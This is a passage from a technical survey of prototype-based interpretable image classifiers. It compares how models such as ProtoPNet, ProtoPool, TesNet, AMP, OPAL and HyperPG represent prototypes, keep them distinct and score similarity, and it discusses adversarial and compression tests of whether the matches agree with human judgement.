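*Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (2025) clusters the patch features of a frozen encoder to obtain part prototypes for each class. It then fixes these prototypes and fine-tunes the encoder with them as anchors. This fine-tuning moves the patch features, whereas ProtoPNet's last step moves the prototypes onto the patches.

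### Distributions instead of points

A single point cannot express how much a pattern varies. Wang and colleagues therefore replaced each point by a Gaussian distribution, a bell-shaped cloud around a mean, in their model MGProto. The spread of the cloud is the same for every prototype and fixed in advance. With the value they chose, the formula for the match between a patch z and a prototype with mean p reduces to

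exp(−π · ‖z − p‖²)

which is 1 when the two coincide, 0.73 at a squared distance of 0.1 and 0.04 at a squared distance of 1. Because the spread is fixed, such a prototype has no more adjustable numbers than an ordinary one. In effect it is still a point, combined with a particular similarity function.

MGProto stores the best-matching patches from recent training images and computes each prototype's mean as a weighted average of them, which keeps the prototypes close to the data. In the bird experiment, projection caused no drop in accuracy. The model can also add up the matches over all classes and leave an image unclassified if it fits none of them, such as a photograph of something other than a bird.

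Vadillo, Santana and colleagues (2024) introduced Prob-PSENN in *Uncertainty-Aware Explanations Through Probabilistic Self-Explainable Neural Networks*. The model learns the mean and shape of one Gaussian per class. To classify an image, it draws a random prototype from each Gaussian, repeats this many times and averages the resulting predictions. A decoder turns the sampled prototypes into images, so the user can see many ways of writing a 7, for example, without anyone having to choose the number of variants in advance.

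The draws also give a range of distances between the image and each class, which Vadillo and colleagues use to measure two kinds of uncertainty about the explanation. If the ranges for two classes overlap, as they may for a digit halfway between a 4 and a 9, the image is ambiguous. If the distances to all classes are large, no prototype explains the image well. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, accuracy rose from 92.0% to 95.6% when the model rejected the 9.2% of test images that were unusually far from all its prototypes. The rejected images were also harder for a model with fixed prototypes, which got 40% of them wrong, compared with 6.8% of the rest.

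Random prototypes did not improve accuracy on their own, since a version with fixed prototypes came within 0.2 percentage points on average. Vadillo and colleagues also found the distributions difficult to learn in spaces with many dimensions and used 20 or 40 in their main experiments. The difficulty probably arises partly because the number of values needed to describe a Gaussian's shape grows quickly, from 820 per class in 40 dimensions to 131,328 in the 512 dimensions of a ResNet34.

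| Model | What the prototype is | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | A latent patch of one training image | The matching region of that image |
| ProtoVAE | A vector that training can place anywhere | An image from the decoder |
| KMEx | The mean of a cluster of embeddings | The nearest training image |
| MGProto | The mean of a Gaussian, averaged from training patches | A nearby training patch |
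| Prob-PSENN | A random draw from the Gaussian of a class | Decoded images of several draws |

### Prototypes that several classes share

All the models in the table assign each prototype to a single class. Many bird species have yellow feathers, so ProtoPNet has to learn a separate yellow prototype for each one, while the separation cost pushes these prototypes apart. Elhadri and colleagues attribute much of the redundancy in early part-prototype models to this one-class assignment, because some parts distinguish groups of classes rather than single classes.

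Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2020), in *ProtoPShare*, remove the duplicates after training. They start from a ProtoPNet with 2,000 bird prototypes and repeatedly merge the most similar pairs. Distance in the embedding space is a bad guide here, since training has separated prototypes with the same meaning. They therefore compare how two prototypes p and q respond to the training images:

similarity of p and q = 1 / Σ_x (g(x, p) − g(x, q))²

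where g(x, p) is the similarity score that image x receives for prototype p. Two prototypes that give nearly the same score to every image count as similar, however far apart they lie. After a merge, one prototype serves both classes and the last layer adapts briefly. In one case, 18 prototypes from 17 species merged into a single one that represented a belly brighter than the wings.

With a ResNet34, accuracy was 74.7% after reducing the 2,000 prototypes to 400, compared with 72.6% for a ProtoPNet trained with 400 prototypes from the start. The theorem on merging in *ProtoPShare* has the same term, log((1+δ)(2−δ)), for each merged prototype. The theorem assumes that merged prototypes lie close together in the embedding space, so it does not cover the distant pairs that the method was designed to find.

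The same group later avoided having to start with 2,000 prototypes. In ProtoPool, which Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2021) describe in *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment*, all bird species share a pool of 202 prototypes. Each species has up to ten slots, and each slot starts with equal probability for every prototype in the pool. Training shifts nearly all of a slot's probability to one prototype. An extra loss term keeps a species from filling several slots with the same prototype.

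With a ResNet34, ProtoPool reached 80.3% accuracy on birds, compared with 79.5% for a ProtoPNet with 1,655 prototypes and 82.7% for TesNet with 2,000. On photographs of 196 car models, ProtoPool reached 89.3% with 195 prototypes, compared with 86.1% for ProtoPNet with 1,960.

When classes share prototypes, each prototype represents a feature rather than a class, and only a combination of prototypes describes a species. With ten slots for each of 200 species, an average prototype in ProtoPool's pool serves about ten species. ProtoPool still projects its prototypes, but for each one it searches the patches of all the classes that share it. The picture used to explain why a bird is a Wilson's warbler may therefore come from a photograph of a prothonotary warbler.

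### Do the weights of an ordinary classifier qualify?

Boubekki and Clemmensen's theorem, that an ordinary convolutional classifier already fits the scheme with its weights as prototypes, is a hard case for any definition. With R latent patches h_1 to h_R and a column of weights w_k for each class, and leaving out the constant that linear layers often add, the score of class k is

((h_1 + … + h_R) / R) · w_k = (h_1 · w_k + … + h_R · w_k) / R

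The left side is the ordinary classifier, and the right side treats w_k as a prototype and compares every patch with it. The two sides are equal because the dot product distributes over addition.

The weight columns meet most of the four conditions. They have the same number of dimensions as the latent patches, so they lie in the embedding space, and the prediction depends entirely on them. A designer could display the training patch with the highest score for each column. But the columns do not represent the data, as their cosines with the embeddings show. In each cell of the table below, the first number is the average cosine with images of the prototype's own class, and the second is the average with all other images.

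| Vectors used as prototypes | Handwritten digits | STL-10 | CUB-200 birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight columns of the classifier | 0.48 / −0.05 | 0.46 / −0.04 | 0.51 / 0.00 |
| KMEx, one prototype per class | 0.88 / 0.32 | 0.79 / 0.42 | 0.93 / 0.47 |
| KMEx, five prototypes per class | 0.83 / 0.30 | 0.84 / 0.34 | 0.87 / 0.45 |

A cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, and a cosine of 0.87 to about 30 degrees. In a plot of twenty sparrow species, the KMEx prototypes lay inside the clusters, but the weight columns rarely lay near the images of their own species, even after Boubekki and Clemmensen rescaled the columns to a matching length.

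The weights end up there because training optimizes them only to separate the classes. Suppose all images of class A have the embedding (2, 1) and all images of class B have (1, 2). The weights (1, −1) for A and (−1, 1) for B separate the classes perfectly, yet A's weights have a cosine of only 0.32 with A's images, and −0.32 with B's. The class means would have a cosine of 1 with their own images, but also 0.8 with those of the other class. KMEx's prototypes likewise have higher cosines with other classes than the weight columns do.

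A high cosine between a prototype and its class does not prove that the prototype represents that class. ProtoPNet's prototypes have cosines close to 1 with nearly everything, partly because its encoder outputs only values between 0 and 1, so no two of its vectors can point in opposite directions. ProtoPNet compares vectors by distance, so distance would be a fairer test of its prototypes.

The linear layer itself is not to blame. Snell and colleagues showed that choosing the nearest class mean is also a linear calculation, because

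−‖z − c_k‖² = −‖z‖² + 2 c_k · z − ‖c_k‖²

and the term ‖z‖² is the same for every class. Their model is thus a linear classifier with weights 2c_k and an added constant −‖c_k‖², and so is KMEx with one prototype per class. Its weights point exactly towards the class means. It has the same form as an ordinary classifier and differs only in the values of its weights and constants.

Even with better placement, the linear layer would have only one weight column per class. Boubekki and Clemmensen tried giving it several columns per class and merging the columns' scores. In these preliminary experiments, a single direction came to dominate each class.

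## How prototypes are kept different from one another

Prototype collapse occurs when several prototypes end up with nearly the same content, so the user sees one pattern repeated. When Gautam and colleagues trained ProtoPNet on QuickDraw, a set of simple drawings of animals and food, all ten prototypes of the class "lion" came from just two training images, five from each, and one of the two images was uninformative.

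The ProtoVAE paper calls a model diverse if its prototypes represent non-overlapping information in the embedding space. However, users look at image regions, and two quite different vectors can match the same region. A model can therefore meet this definition and still show users the same wing for five different prototypes.

### Why ordinary training favours collapse

ProtoPNet's training loss compares patches with prototypes, but never the prototypes of a class with one another. The classification error falls most with prototypes that best separate the classes, even if they are near-duplicates. Suppose a wing pattern scores 5 on photographs of its own species and 1 on other birds, while the legs score 3 and 2. A second wing prototype widens the gap between the right class and the wrong ones by 4, and a leg prototype widens it by only 1. *Diverse by Design* (Lin and Wright, 2026) shows a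 ProtoPNet class in which six of the ten prototypes converged on nearly the same wing pattern.

The embeddings themselves may also contract. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) studied networks that continued training after they had stopped making errors on the training images. The last-layer activations of each class gathered around the class mean until the variation within the class became negligible, which they named neural collapse. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *This Looks Distinctly Like That*, derive prototype collapse from this. If every feature of class c converges to the class mean μ_c, they argue, then so does every prototype of the class:

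p_c,k → μ_c for all k

Neural collapse does not necessarily make a class's part prototypes alike, so calling this a geometric inevitability is too strong. Neural collapse describes one vector per image, whereas a part prototype matches single patches. For example, if every photograph of a species had two patches, a head with feature vector (1, 0) and a wing with feature vector (0, 1), the average would always be (0.5, 0.5). The image vectors would have collapsed completely, but the head and wing vectors would remain distinct.

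Even image-level embeddings can retain differences between subtypes of a class after training. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs and trained a network on the five labels until it converged. They then recovered the original ten classes by clustering its embeddings. The classification loss, however, does little to make the prototypes represent different subtypes.

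*Why Prototypes Collapse* (2025) studies networks that use prototypes to learn from unlabelled images, and attributes collapse to joint training. When a single loss updates both the encoder and the prototypes, training can follow a shortcut that makes the prototypes alike. The extent depends on the task. In DINOv2, 98% of the prototypes for whole images collapsed, compared with 15.9% of those for patches. The paper's remedy is to update the prototypes with a separate objective. KMEx separates the prototypes from encoder training further by leaving the encoder fixed.

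### A penalty for similar prototypes

Most designers keep joint training and add a term to the loss. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Image Recognition by Constructing Transparent Embedding Space*, reasoned that people recognise a bird by its head, legs and tail, which have little meaning in common, so the vectors for these parts should have little in common either. Their model, TesNet, keeps every prototype at length 1 and penalises

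L_orth = Σ_c ‖B_c B_cᵀ − I‖²

In the term ‖B_c B_cᵀ − I‖², the M rows of the matrix B_c are the prototypes of class c, I is the identity matrix, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The entries of B_c B_cᵀ are the cosines between prototypes, so the term is the sum of the squared cosines between different prototypes, with each pair counted twice. It is 0 when all prototypes of a class are at right angles to one another. With ten prototypes per class, it is 90 when they all coincide.

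This penalty is soft, because training can let it rise to reduce other terms in the loss. Wang and colleagues give its weight as 0.0001 in their supplementary material. By the formula, the penalty would add 1.8 to the loss if the prototypes collapsed completely in all 200 bird species, but only 0.018 if the cosines between prototypes of the same class were all 0.1.

A further term pushes different classes apart by increasing the distance between the subspaces that their prototypes span. The subspace of a class consists of all weighted sums of its prototypes. This term helped accuracy more than the orthonormality term, which changed accuracy by −1.3 to +0.7 points on birds and −1.0 to +0.6 on cars across six encoders. Adding the term between classes then raised accuracy by 0.7 to 2.4 points on birds and 0.1 to 2.2 on cars.

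The orthonormality term was mainly meant to keep prototypes different from one another, not to improve accuracy. In a single example chosen by TesNet's designers, a photograph of a European goldfinch, the three most influential prototypes in ProtoPNet all showed the wing, while TesNet's showed the wing, the head and the brown plumage.

In TesNet, projection partly undoes the separation between prototypes. It replaces each prototype b with the patch z that has the largest dot product z · b, and nothing keeps these patches at right angles. Suppose a class has the prototypes (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the patches (5, 5), (3, 0) and (0, 3). The patch (5, 5) has the largest dot product with both prototypes, so the two perpendicular prototypes become identical.

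### ProtoVAE's orthonormality term

ProtoVAE has a similar penalty but first subtracts the mean of the class's prototypes. Let φ_1 to φ_M be the prototypes of one class, φ̄ their mean, and V the matrix with the columns φ_1 − φ̄ to φ_M − φ̄. Each class then contributes

‖VᵀV − I‖²

to the loss. This asks for M deviations of length 1, all at right angles, which is impossible. Deviations from a mean always sum to zero, and perpendicular vectors of length 1 cannot.

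The term equals the sum of (λ_i − 1)² over the M eigenvalues λ_i of VᵀV. Because the deviations sum to zero, one eigenvalue is always 0 and contributes 1. At best the other M − 1 eigenvalues all equal 1, so the minimum is 1 per class. If all the prototypes in a class coincide, every eigenvalue is 0 and the term equals M, which was 5 or 10 in the experiments. The term therefore still penalizes collapse far more than the best arrangement.

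At the minimum, each deviation has the squared length 1 − 1/M, and each pair has the dot product −1/M. The squared distance between any two prototypes of the class is then

2 · (1 − 1/M) + 2/M = 2

Three prototypes form an equilateral triangle with sides of √2, four form a regular tetrahedron, and so on. The term thus spaces the prototypes evenly around their mean instead of placing them at right angles. With five prototypes, the angle between two deviations is about 104 degrees. (The printed formula for φ̄ leaves out the division by M, although the text calls it the mean. Taken literally, it would allow a minimum of 0, but any two prototypes would still end up √2 apart.)

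Subtracting the mean, as ProtoVAE does, helps when prototypes represent whole images, because two ways of writing a 7 share most of their strokes. For example, the prototypes (0.9, 0.8, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.1, 0.8), whose first number represents what they share, have a cosine similarity of 0.66, so TesNet's term would push them apart. Subtracting their mean gives (0, 0.35, −0.35) and (0, −0.35, 0.35), which contain only the difference. ProtoVAE's term acts only on these deviations, so it does not penalize the prototypes for what they share.

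The term also sets how far apart the prototypes should be. The two 7s in the worked example, at (1, 1) and (4, 1), are 3 apart. The term is 13.25 for them but 2 for two identical prototypes, so it would pull these 7s together until they were √2 apart. The encoder trains at the same time and can adapt the embedding space to this spacing. But the term still favors equal distances, even if two subtypes are nearly alike and a third is very different.

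When Gautam and colleagues removed the term that keeps prototypes different, the decoded digit prototypes collapsed to the centre of their class. Accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 99.2%, so on an easy dataset it is a very poor measure of prototype diversity.

### Orthogonality as a constraint

Jia and colleagues object that the classification loss can overpower any soft penalty. Their method, AMP (Adaptive Manifold Prototypes), allows only sets of prototypes that satisfy

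UᵀU = I

where the columns of U are the K prototypes of one class. The set of all such matrices is called the Stiefel manifold. After each training step, the method restores the right angles with a QR factorisation, a standard procedure that turns a set of vectors into perpendicular ones of length 1. The prototypes of a class therefore cannot coincide at any point in training.

The score of class c is

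Σ_k σ_c,k · max_r (u_c,k · z_r)²

where u_c,k is a prototype, z_r is the latent patch at region r and σ_c,k is a learned weight that cannot be negative. A penalty on the weights sets many of them to exactly 0, which removes those prototypes. Each class starts with ten, but most bird images activate three and most car images four.

Keeping prototypes at right angles does not by itself determine which prototypes the model learns. For example, a patch at (3, 4) has squared dot products of 9 and 16 with the prototypes (1, 0) and (0, 1), for a total of 25. If the prototypes are rotated to (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), the squared dot products become 25 and 0. The total is the same, but the explanation now has one contribution instead of two. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the learned weights remove only part of this freedom, so they add two soft penalties to produce distinct parts, both based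 on a map of where each prototype responds. One lowers the entropy of each map, which concentrates the response in a small area. The other lowers the average cosine between the maps of different prototypes, so that they respond in different places.

Jia and colleagues tested AMP on CUB-200, a bird dataset, and on Stanford Cars, which has 196 car models. The table gives results with a ResNet50. For CUB-200, the network was pretrained on iNaturalist, a collection of nature photographs. Consistency measures how reliably a prototype matches the same labelled body part in different images.

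| Model | Accuracy, birds | Accuracy, cars | Consistency, birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ResNet50 | 85.1% | 88.0% | |
| ProtoPNet | 84.0% | 88.7% | 56.0 |
| TesNet | 86.2% | 89.6% | 61.5 |
| AMP | 88.4% | 92.0% | 76.8 |
| AMP without the orthogonality constraint | 85.2% | 90.2% | 65.0 |
| AMP without the entropy penalty | 87.0% | 91.1% | 73.2 |
| AMP without the overlap penalty | 88.1% | 91.6% | 74.6 |
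| AMP without the learned weights | 87.9% | 91.8% | 75.8 |

With three other encoders, AMP scored between 84.2% and 87.8% on birds and between 90.4% and 92.5% on cars, ahead of every other prototype-based model in the comparison. In the ablation, removing the constraint lowered the scores the most, so the constraint helps. The ablation does not show that it helps by preventing collapse, because the scores don't count duplicate prototypes or measure how far the features contracted. More direct evidence comes from a study in which 50 people judged, among other things, how distinct the highlighted regions were. AMP did significantly better than ProtoPNet and TesNet.

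### Prototypes fixed in advance

OPAL's prototypes are the fixed axes of its embedding space, so training cannot move them together. With C classes and m prototypes per class, there are C · m axes, or 1,000 for 200 bird species with five prototypes each. For each axis, the network computes a map of how strongly each region matches that prototype. At every region, a softmax converts the 1,000 values into positive shares that add up to 1. The model then takes the largest share from each map and rescales the resulting vector to unit length, which gives the embedding z.

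Each class has a fixed target, called its anchor,

a_c = (p_c,1 + … + p_c,m) / √m

and the score of the class is −‖z − a_c‖. The anchor rewards evidence from all the prototypes of the class. If z lies entirely on the five axes of the right class and is spread evenly over them, its distance to the anchor is 0. If z lies on only one of them, the distance is about 1.05.

Carretero and colleagues also measured whether the prototypes of a class peak in different regions of the image. Their score is 0% when every prototype peaks in a different region and 100% when they all peak in the same one. If five prototypes peak in three different regions, the score is 50%. The team tested the model with and without the softmax, using a ConvNeXt-Tiny encoder on images of birds, cars, 37 breeds of cats and dogs, 120 dog breeds and 102 kinds of flowers.

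| | Birds | Cars | Pets | Dogs | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, plain ConvNeXt-Tiny | 84.2% | 87.8% | 91.0% | 85.3% | 95.6% |
| Accuracy, OPAL | 85.6% | 90.3% | 92.8% | 86.9% | 96.1% |
| Accuracy, OPAL without softmax | 82.0% | 85.5% | 93.2% | 87.2% | 94.0% |
| Spatial collapse, OPAL | 1.7% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 0.1% |
| Spatial collapse, OPAL without softmax | 77.3% | 78.7% | 93.2% | 93.6% | 72.1% |

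Both versions have perfectly orthogonal prototypes. But without the softmax, the five prototypes of a bird species peaked in fewer than two different regions on average. This collapsed version was slightly more accurate than the other on pets and dogs.

Orthogonality in OPAL only means that each prototype has its own output channel, so five channels could still respond to the same part of an image, such as an ear. The softmax discourages this because channels that peak in the same region have to share a total of 1.

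The orthogonal anchors improve accuracy by an average of 4.07 points in matched comparisons. But Carretero and colleagues did not test a version with the projection, softmax and maximum but no anchors, so their results do not show whether the anchors contribute to diversity. Across nine encoders and five datasets, OPAL matched or beat the plain network in 39 of 45 cases. On ImageNet, it scored 76.1%, compared with 76.7% for the plain network.

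### Do orthogonal prototypes look different to a person?

OPAL's ablation shows that prototypes separated by angle need not cover different image regions. Lin and Wright therefore give each of a class's ten prototypes a different input. Their model splits the features among ten attention heads, each of which combines information from across the image in its own way, and compares each prototype with the output of a different head. They also measure diversity with labelled bird parts instead of angles. Their score falls when prototypes for the same part cover the same pixels, and when most prototypes are concentrated on a few parts. Two wing prototypes do not count as redundant if one covers the tip and the other the wing bar.

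On this scale from 0 to 1, ProtoPNet scored 0.152 and the new model 0.277. Adding a further penalty for responding to the background raised the new model's score to 0.427, but this penalty requires an outline of the bird in each training image. So the outlines contributed at least as much as the separate heads. PixPNet, an earlier model, had the highest diversity, 0.450, but by far the lowest score for matching actual bird parts. High diversity doesn't guarantee that prototypes match bird parts, because they can also differ by showing different bits of foliage.

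Forcing prototypes apart can push some of them onto uninformative regions or the background. Carretero and colleagues saw this when they raised the number of prototypes per class from five to ten, and accuracy on birds fell from 85.6% to 84.5%. They suggest that a class has only a limited number of distinctive regions. Gautam and colleagues note a related limitation in ProtoVAE, which gives every digit the same number of prototypes even though people write the digit 4 in more ways than the digit 1. They propose pruning the surplus. AMP's learned weights already do something similar, but they don't help when two real subtypes resemble each other, because the remaining prototypes must still be at right angles. KMEx uses k-means, which doesn't have this constraint, so it can keep two centres close together where the data contain two similar groups.

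## How similarity to a prototype is scored

A prototype affects the prediction only through its similarity score, so the scoring formula determines which images or patches count as alike. The explanation also uses this score. If ProtoPNet shows a user two birds' heads with a high similarity score, the user will assume that the heads look alike.

### Distance, direction and length

Most similarity functions start from one of three quantities. For a latent patch z and a prototype p, they are:

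squared distance: d² = ‖z − p‖²

dot product: z · p

cosine: (z · p) / (‖z‖ · ‖p‖)

The squared distance is 0 when z and p coincide and grows as they move apart, so a model has to apply a decreasing function to it to get a similarity. The cosine depends only on the directions of z and p and ranges from −1 to 1. The dot product is the cosine multiplied by the lengths of both vectors, and it has no upper limit.

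The best-matching patch can depend on which of the three measures is used. The table compares three patches with a prototype at (1, 1) and includes the score that ProtoPNet computes from the squared distance.

| Patch | Squared distance | ProtoPNet's score | Cosine | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 1.61 | 0.95 | 1.5 |
| (3, 3) | 8 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 6 |
| (4, 0) | 10 | 0.10 | 0.71 | 4 |

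By distance, (1, 0.5) is the best match. By cosine similarity, the best match is (3, 3), which points in exactly the same direction as the prototype. The dot product ranks (4, 0) above (1, 0.5) because (4, 0) is much longer, even though it points 45 degrees away from the prototype. A latent patch tends to be long where the encoder's filters respond strongly. A high dot product can therefore come from the right pattern or just from a strong response, and the user cannot tell which.

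If both vectors have length 1, the distance d between them satisfies d² = 2 − 2 · cosine, so distance and cosine rank all patches in the same order. The choice between them therefore depends mostly on whether vector length should affect the score. Of the 15 prototype-based models listed in *HyperPG* (Li, Rudolf and colleagues, 2026), seven use distance, five use the cosine, two use Gaussians, and TesNet is in a separate category.

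### Why near matches dominate ProtoPNet's score

ProtoPNet inverts the squared distance with the formula from the projection theorem:

score = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The constant ε keeps the score finite when d² is 0. With the natural logarithm and ε = 0.0001, the scores are as follows:

| d² | (d² + 1) / (d² + ε) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 9.21 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 4.61 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.69 |
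| 4 | 1.25 | 0.22 |

Reducing a patch's squared distance d² from the prototype from 4 to 1 adds only 0.47 to its score. Reducing it from 1 to 0.01 adds 3.91, and from 0.01 to 0 adds another 4.61. When d² is small but well above ε, the score is roughly −log d², so every tenfold reduction in d² adds about 2.3. If all matches have the same weight, one at 0.01 contributes more than six at 1 combined.

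This suits an explanation that rests on a few strong matches, but it makes the scores hard to interpret. The woodpecker's head scored 6.499 and its wing 4.392. If ε was 0.0001, the squared distances were about 0.0014 and 0.012. ProtoPNet's encoder outputs values between 0 and 1, so with 128 channels the squared distance could in principle reach 128. Both matches are extremely close on that scale, but the head's score is about 1.5 times the wing's.

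The constant ε affects how much more an exact match scores than a near match. With ε = 0.01, an exact match would score 4.61 and a match at 0.01 would score 3.92, so the exact match would no longer score twice as much.

At large distances, the formula's scores differ little, from 0.10 at a squared distance of 10 to 0.05 at 20. Most points in a space with many dimensions are far from one another, and Li, Rudolf and colleagues give this as the reason distance-based prototypes work less well there.

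### Gaussian scores on a sphere

HyperPG combines the cosine with a Gaussian. Each prototype consists of a direction α, called the anchor, and two learned numbers, μ and σ. Its score for a patch z is

N(cos(z, α); μ, σ) / (G(1; μ, σ) − G(−1; μ, σ))

Here N is the height of a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and G is the share of the area under the curve to the left of a value. The denominator corrects for cosines always lying between −1 and 1.

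The score is highest when the cosine equals μ. With μ = 1, the best patches point in the same direction as the anchor, as with an ordinary cosine prototype. With μ = 0.5, the best patches are those at 60 degrees to the anchor, which form a ring around it. Covering this ring would take a very large number of ordinary prototypes. For the three patches in the first table, an anchor in the direction of (1, 1) with μ = 0.7 and σ = 0.1 gives scores of 0.18, 0.04 and 3.98. The patch (4, 0), which ranked last by distance and by cosine, now ranks first.

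This flexibility weakens the explanation. Two patches on the 60-degree ring can be 120 degrees apart and both get the top score, so a user who sees one learns little about the other. The height of the peak also depends on σ. For μ = 0.5, it is about 4 with σ = 0.1 and about 40 with σ = 0.01, so scores from different prototypes have no common scale.

### Does the sphere improve accuracy?

Li, Rudolf and colleagues put the four kinds of prototype into the same ProtoPNet architecture and trained each version in two ways. The full scheme was ProtoPNet's own, with separate stages, a warm-up phase and changing learning rates. The simple scheme used one optimiser and one learning rate throughout. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. The first five columns are for birds, and the last two are for cars and flowers with a ResNet50.

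| | ResNet50, full | DenseNet121, full | ResNet50, simple | DenseNet121, simple | ViT-B16, simple | Cars, simple | Flowers, simple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box counterpart | 79.2 | 75.5 | 79.2 | 75.5 | 78.5 | 85.2 | 90.0 |
| Distance (ProtoPNet) | 73.9 | 76.4 | 61.4 | 57.8 | 23.4 | 75.4 | 70.7 |
| Gaussian | 6.4 | 75.7 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 4.2 | 73.0 | 74.8 |
| Cosine | 78.5 | 80.4 | 71.7 | 68.7 | 69.2 | 79.6 | 85.5 |
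| HyperPG | 77.8 | 78.7 | 74.3 | 70.7 | 72.9 | 79.0 | 87.8 |

With full training on birds, the plain cosine was 4.6 and 4.0 points more accurate than distance, and HyperPG was 3.9 and 2.3 points more accurate than distance. HyperPG overtook the cosine on birds only with simple training. Compared with full training, simple training lowered HyperPG's accuracy by 3.5 and 8.0 points and distance's by 12.5 and 18.6. The spherical versions also reached their final accuracy within 20 passes through the data, while distance took more than 200. The main benefit of the sphere may therefore be that it needs less tuning.

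The size of that benefit is uncertain. An earlier version of the comparison, *An Overview of Prototype Formulations for Interpretable Deep Learning* (Li, Rudolf and colleagues, 2024), reported only 36.2% accuracy on cars and 15.0% on flowers for distance-based prototypes. The other figures for these two datasets are the same in both versions, so the cosine's lead on cars shrank from 43.4 points to 4.2 because the distance-based result improved. The earlier version also found that adding prototypes per class lowered the accuracy of the distance and Gaussian versions but barely affected the spherical ones.

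ProtoPFormer, which Li, Rudolf and colleagues class as a distance-based model, slightly outperformed the plain transformer on bird classification. Their conclusion that spherical prototypes are the only viable option for vision transformers is too strong, since they tried the transformer only with simple training.

Higher accuracy did not make the matches easier to understand. For one test photograph, *HyperPG* shows the three training patches closest to a prototype under each formula. With the cosine, all three came from the wrong species, while with the HyperPG formula, two came from the right one. This is only one example, but it shows that a prototype can help identify a species even when its closest matches are from other species.

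### From a grid of scores to one number

ProtoPNet reduces a prototype's 49 patch scores to their maximum, whereas an ordinary convolutional classifier in effect averages them. ProtoPool uses what Rymarczyk and colleagues call focal similarity:

focal similarity = maximum score − average score

Suppose three prototypes produce the following scores on the same photograph.

| What the prototype matches | Scores of the 49 patches | Maximum | Average | Focal |
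|---|---|---|---|---|
| A beak | 6 for one patch, 0.2 for the others | 6.0 | 0.3 | 5.7 |
| Plumage across half the image | 6 for 25 patches, 0.2 for the others | 6.0 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Foliage across the whole image | 6 for all patches | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0.0 |

The maximum doesn't show how much of the image matches, so the three prototypes appear to match equally well. It does give the position of the best match, although the region shown to the user may be misplaced. It also limits what the model learns from each photograph, because only the best patch determines how training adjusts the prototype. Averaging uses every patch, but the beak then has little effect on the score.

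Focal similarity removes the foliage, as Rymarczyk and colleagues intended, but it also halves the plumage's score, even though plumage may be the best way to recognise a yellow bird. The plumage's score falls further as the camera gets closer to the bird, because the plumage fills more patches.

To test whether focal similarity picks out more noticeable features, Rymarczyk and colleagues showed 40 people training images with the matched area highlighted. Each person rated 60 images from 1 (least salient) to 5 (most salient). ProtoPool's average rating was 3.66 with focal similarity and 2.85 with ProtoPNet's maximum similarity. Its accuracy on birds was nearly the same with both, at 85.5% and 85.3% respectively. Participants rated only how much the highlighted feature stood out, not how closely it resembled the prototype.

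### Images altered to break the likeness

Chen and colleagues argue that a high score means some patch lies very close to the prototype, and that the image therefore contains a similar concept. The first claim follows from the formula, but the second depends on whether the encoder places patches close together for the same reasons a person would.

In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) proposed that ProtoPNet should score two patches as similar if, and only if, they look similar to a person. They tested both directions of this condition with ProtoPNets trained on bird photographs.

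The first experiment tested whether a prototype's match could be moved to an absurd place. It started with a correctly classified photograph and one of its best-matching prototypes, such as a head. An optimisation procedure then changed the relevant pixels to raise the prototype's score somewhere else and lower it at the original location. Each pixel changed by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, too little for people to notice. In one example, the head prototype then matched the bird's stomach more strongly than it had matched the head, while the predicted species stayed the same.

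They repeated this on 200 photographs, trying the five best-matching prototypes of each and counting a success if the match moved for at least one of them. The success rate was 99.5% with a ResNet-18 and 93.0% with a ResNet-34. Training on similarly disturbed images lowered these rates to 34% and 27%, but accuracy on normal photographs also fell, from 75.8% to 56.3% with the ResNet-18 and from 79.6% to 58.8% with the ResNet-34.

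Deliberately constructed noise misleads most neural networks, so the second experiment matters more in practice. Hoffmann and colleagues picked 100 of the 200 species at random and saved their training photographs as JPEG files at 20% quality. Such differences in compression can arise by accident when a dataset combines pictures from different sources. They tested the trained models once with the same species compressed and once with the original photographs.

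| Encoder | Compressed as in training | Original photographs |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% |

The models had learned to use traces of compression as a sign of the species. Any classifier might do this, but a ProtoPNet user would see two matching heads and have no reason to suspect the file format. In the published examples, the best prototype's score dropped sharply when the compression was removed, although the photograph looked almost the same to a person.

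Giving each training image a 50% chance of compression, regardless of species, largely fixed this fault. The two test accuracies then differed by less than 2 points, and the similarity scores became much steadier. This remedy works only for disturbances the designers anticipate.

### What people see in ordinary matches

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 online studies with unaltered photographs and 50 participants each. The studies covered ProtoPNet, two heat-map methods and ProtoTree, which arranges its prototypes in a decision tree. Participants rated how similar each prototype looked to its matched region. For ProtoTree, these ratings had almost no correlation with the model's similarity scores (0.06).

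For ProtoPNet, the rank correlations were −0.25 and −0.52 in two studies, and neither was significant (p = 0.49 and 0.12). This is weak evidence for the gap that Kim, Meister and colleagues see between human and model judgement. The p-values are consistent with only ten data points, probably the ten ranked prototypes of an explanation. With so few points, even a correlation of 0.6 would not be significant. If rank 1 meant the highest score, the negative correlations would suggest some agreement between people and the model.

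HIVE also tested whether the matches helped people judge predictions. Participants found 73.2% of ProtoPNet's correct bird predictions convincing, but also 53.6% of its wrong ones. In another task, they saw explanations for four possible species and picked the right one in 54.5% of cases with ProtoPNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree, compared with 25% by guessing. The participants were not bird experts and saw simplified explanations.

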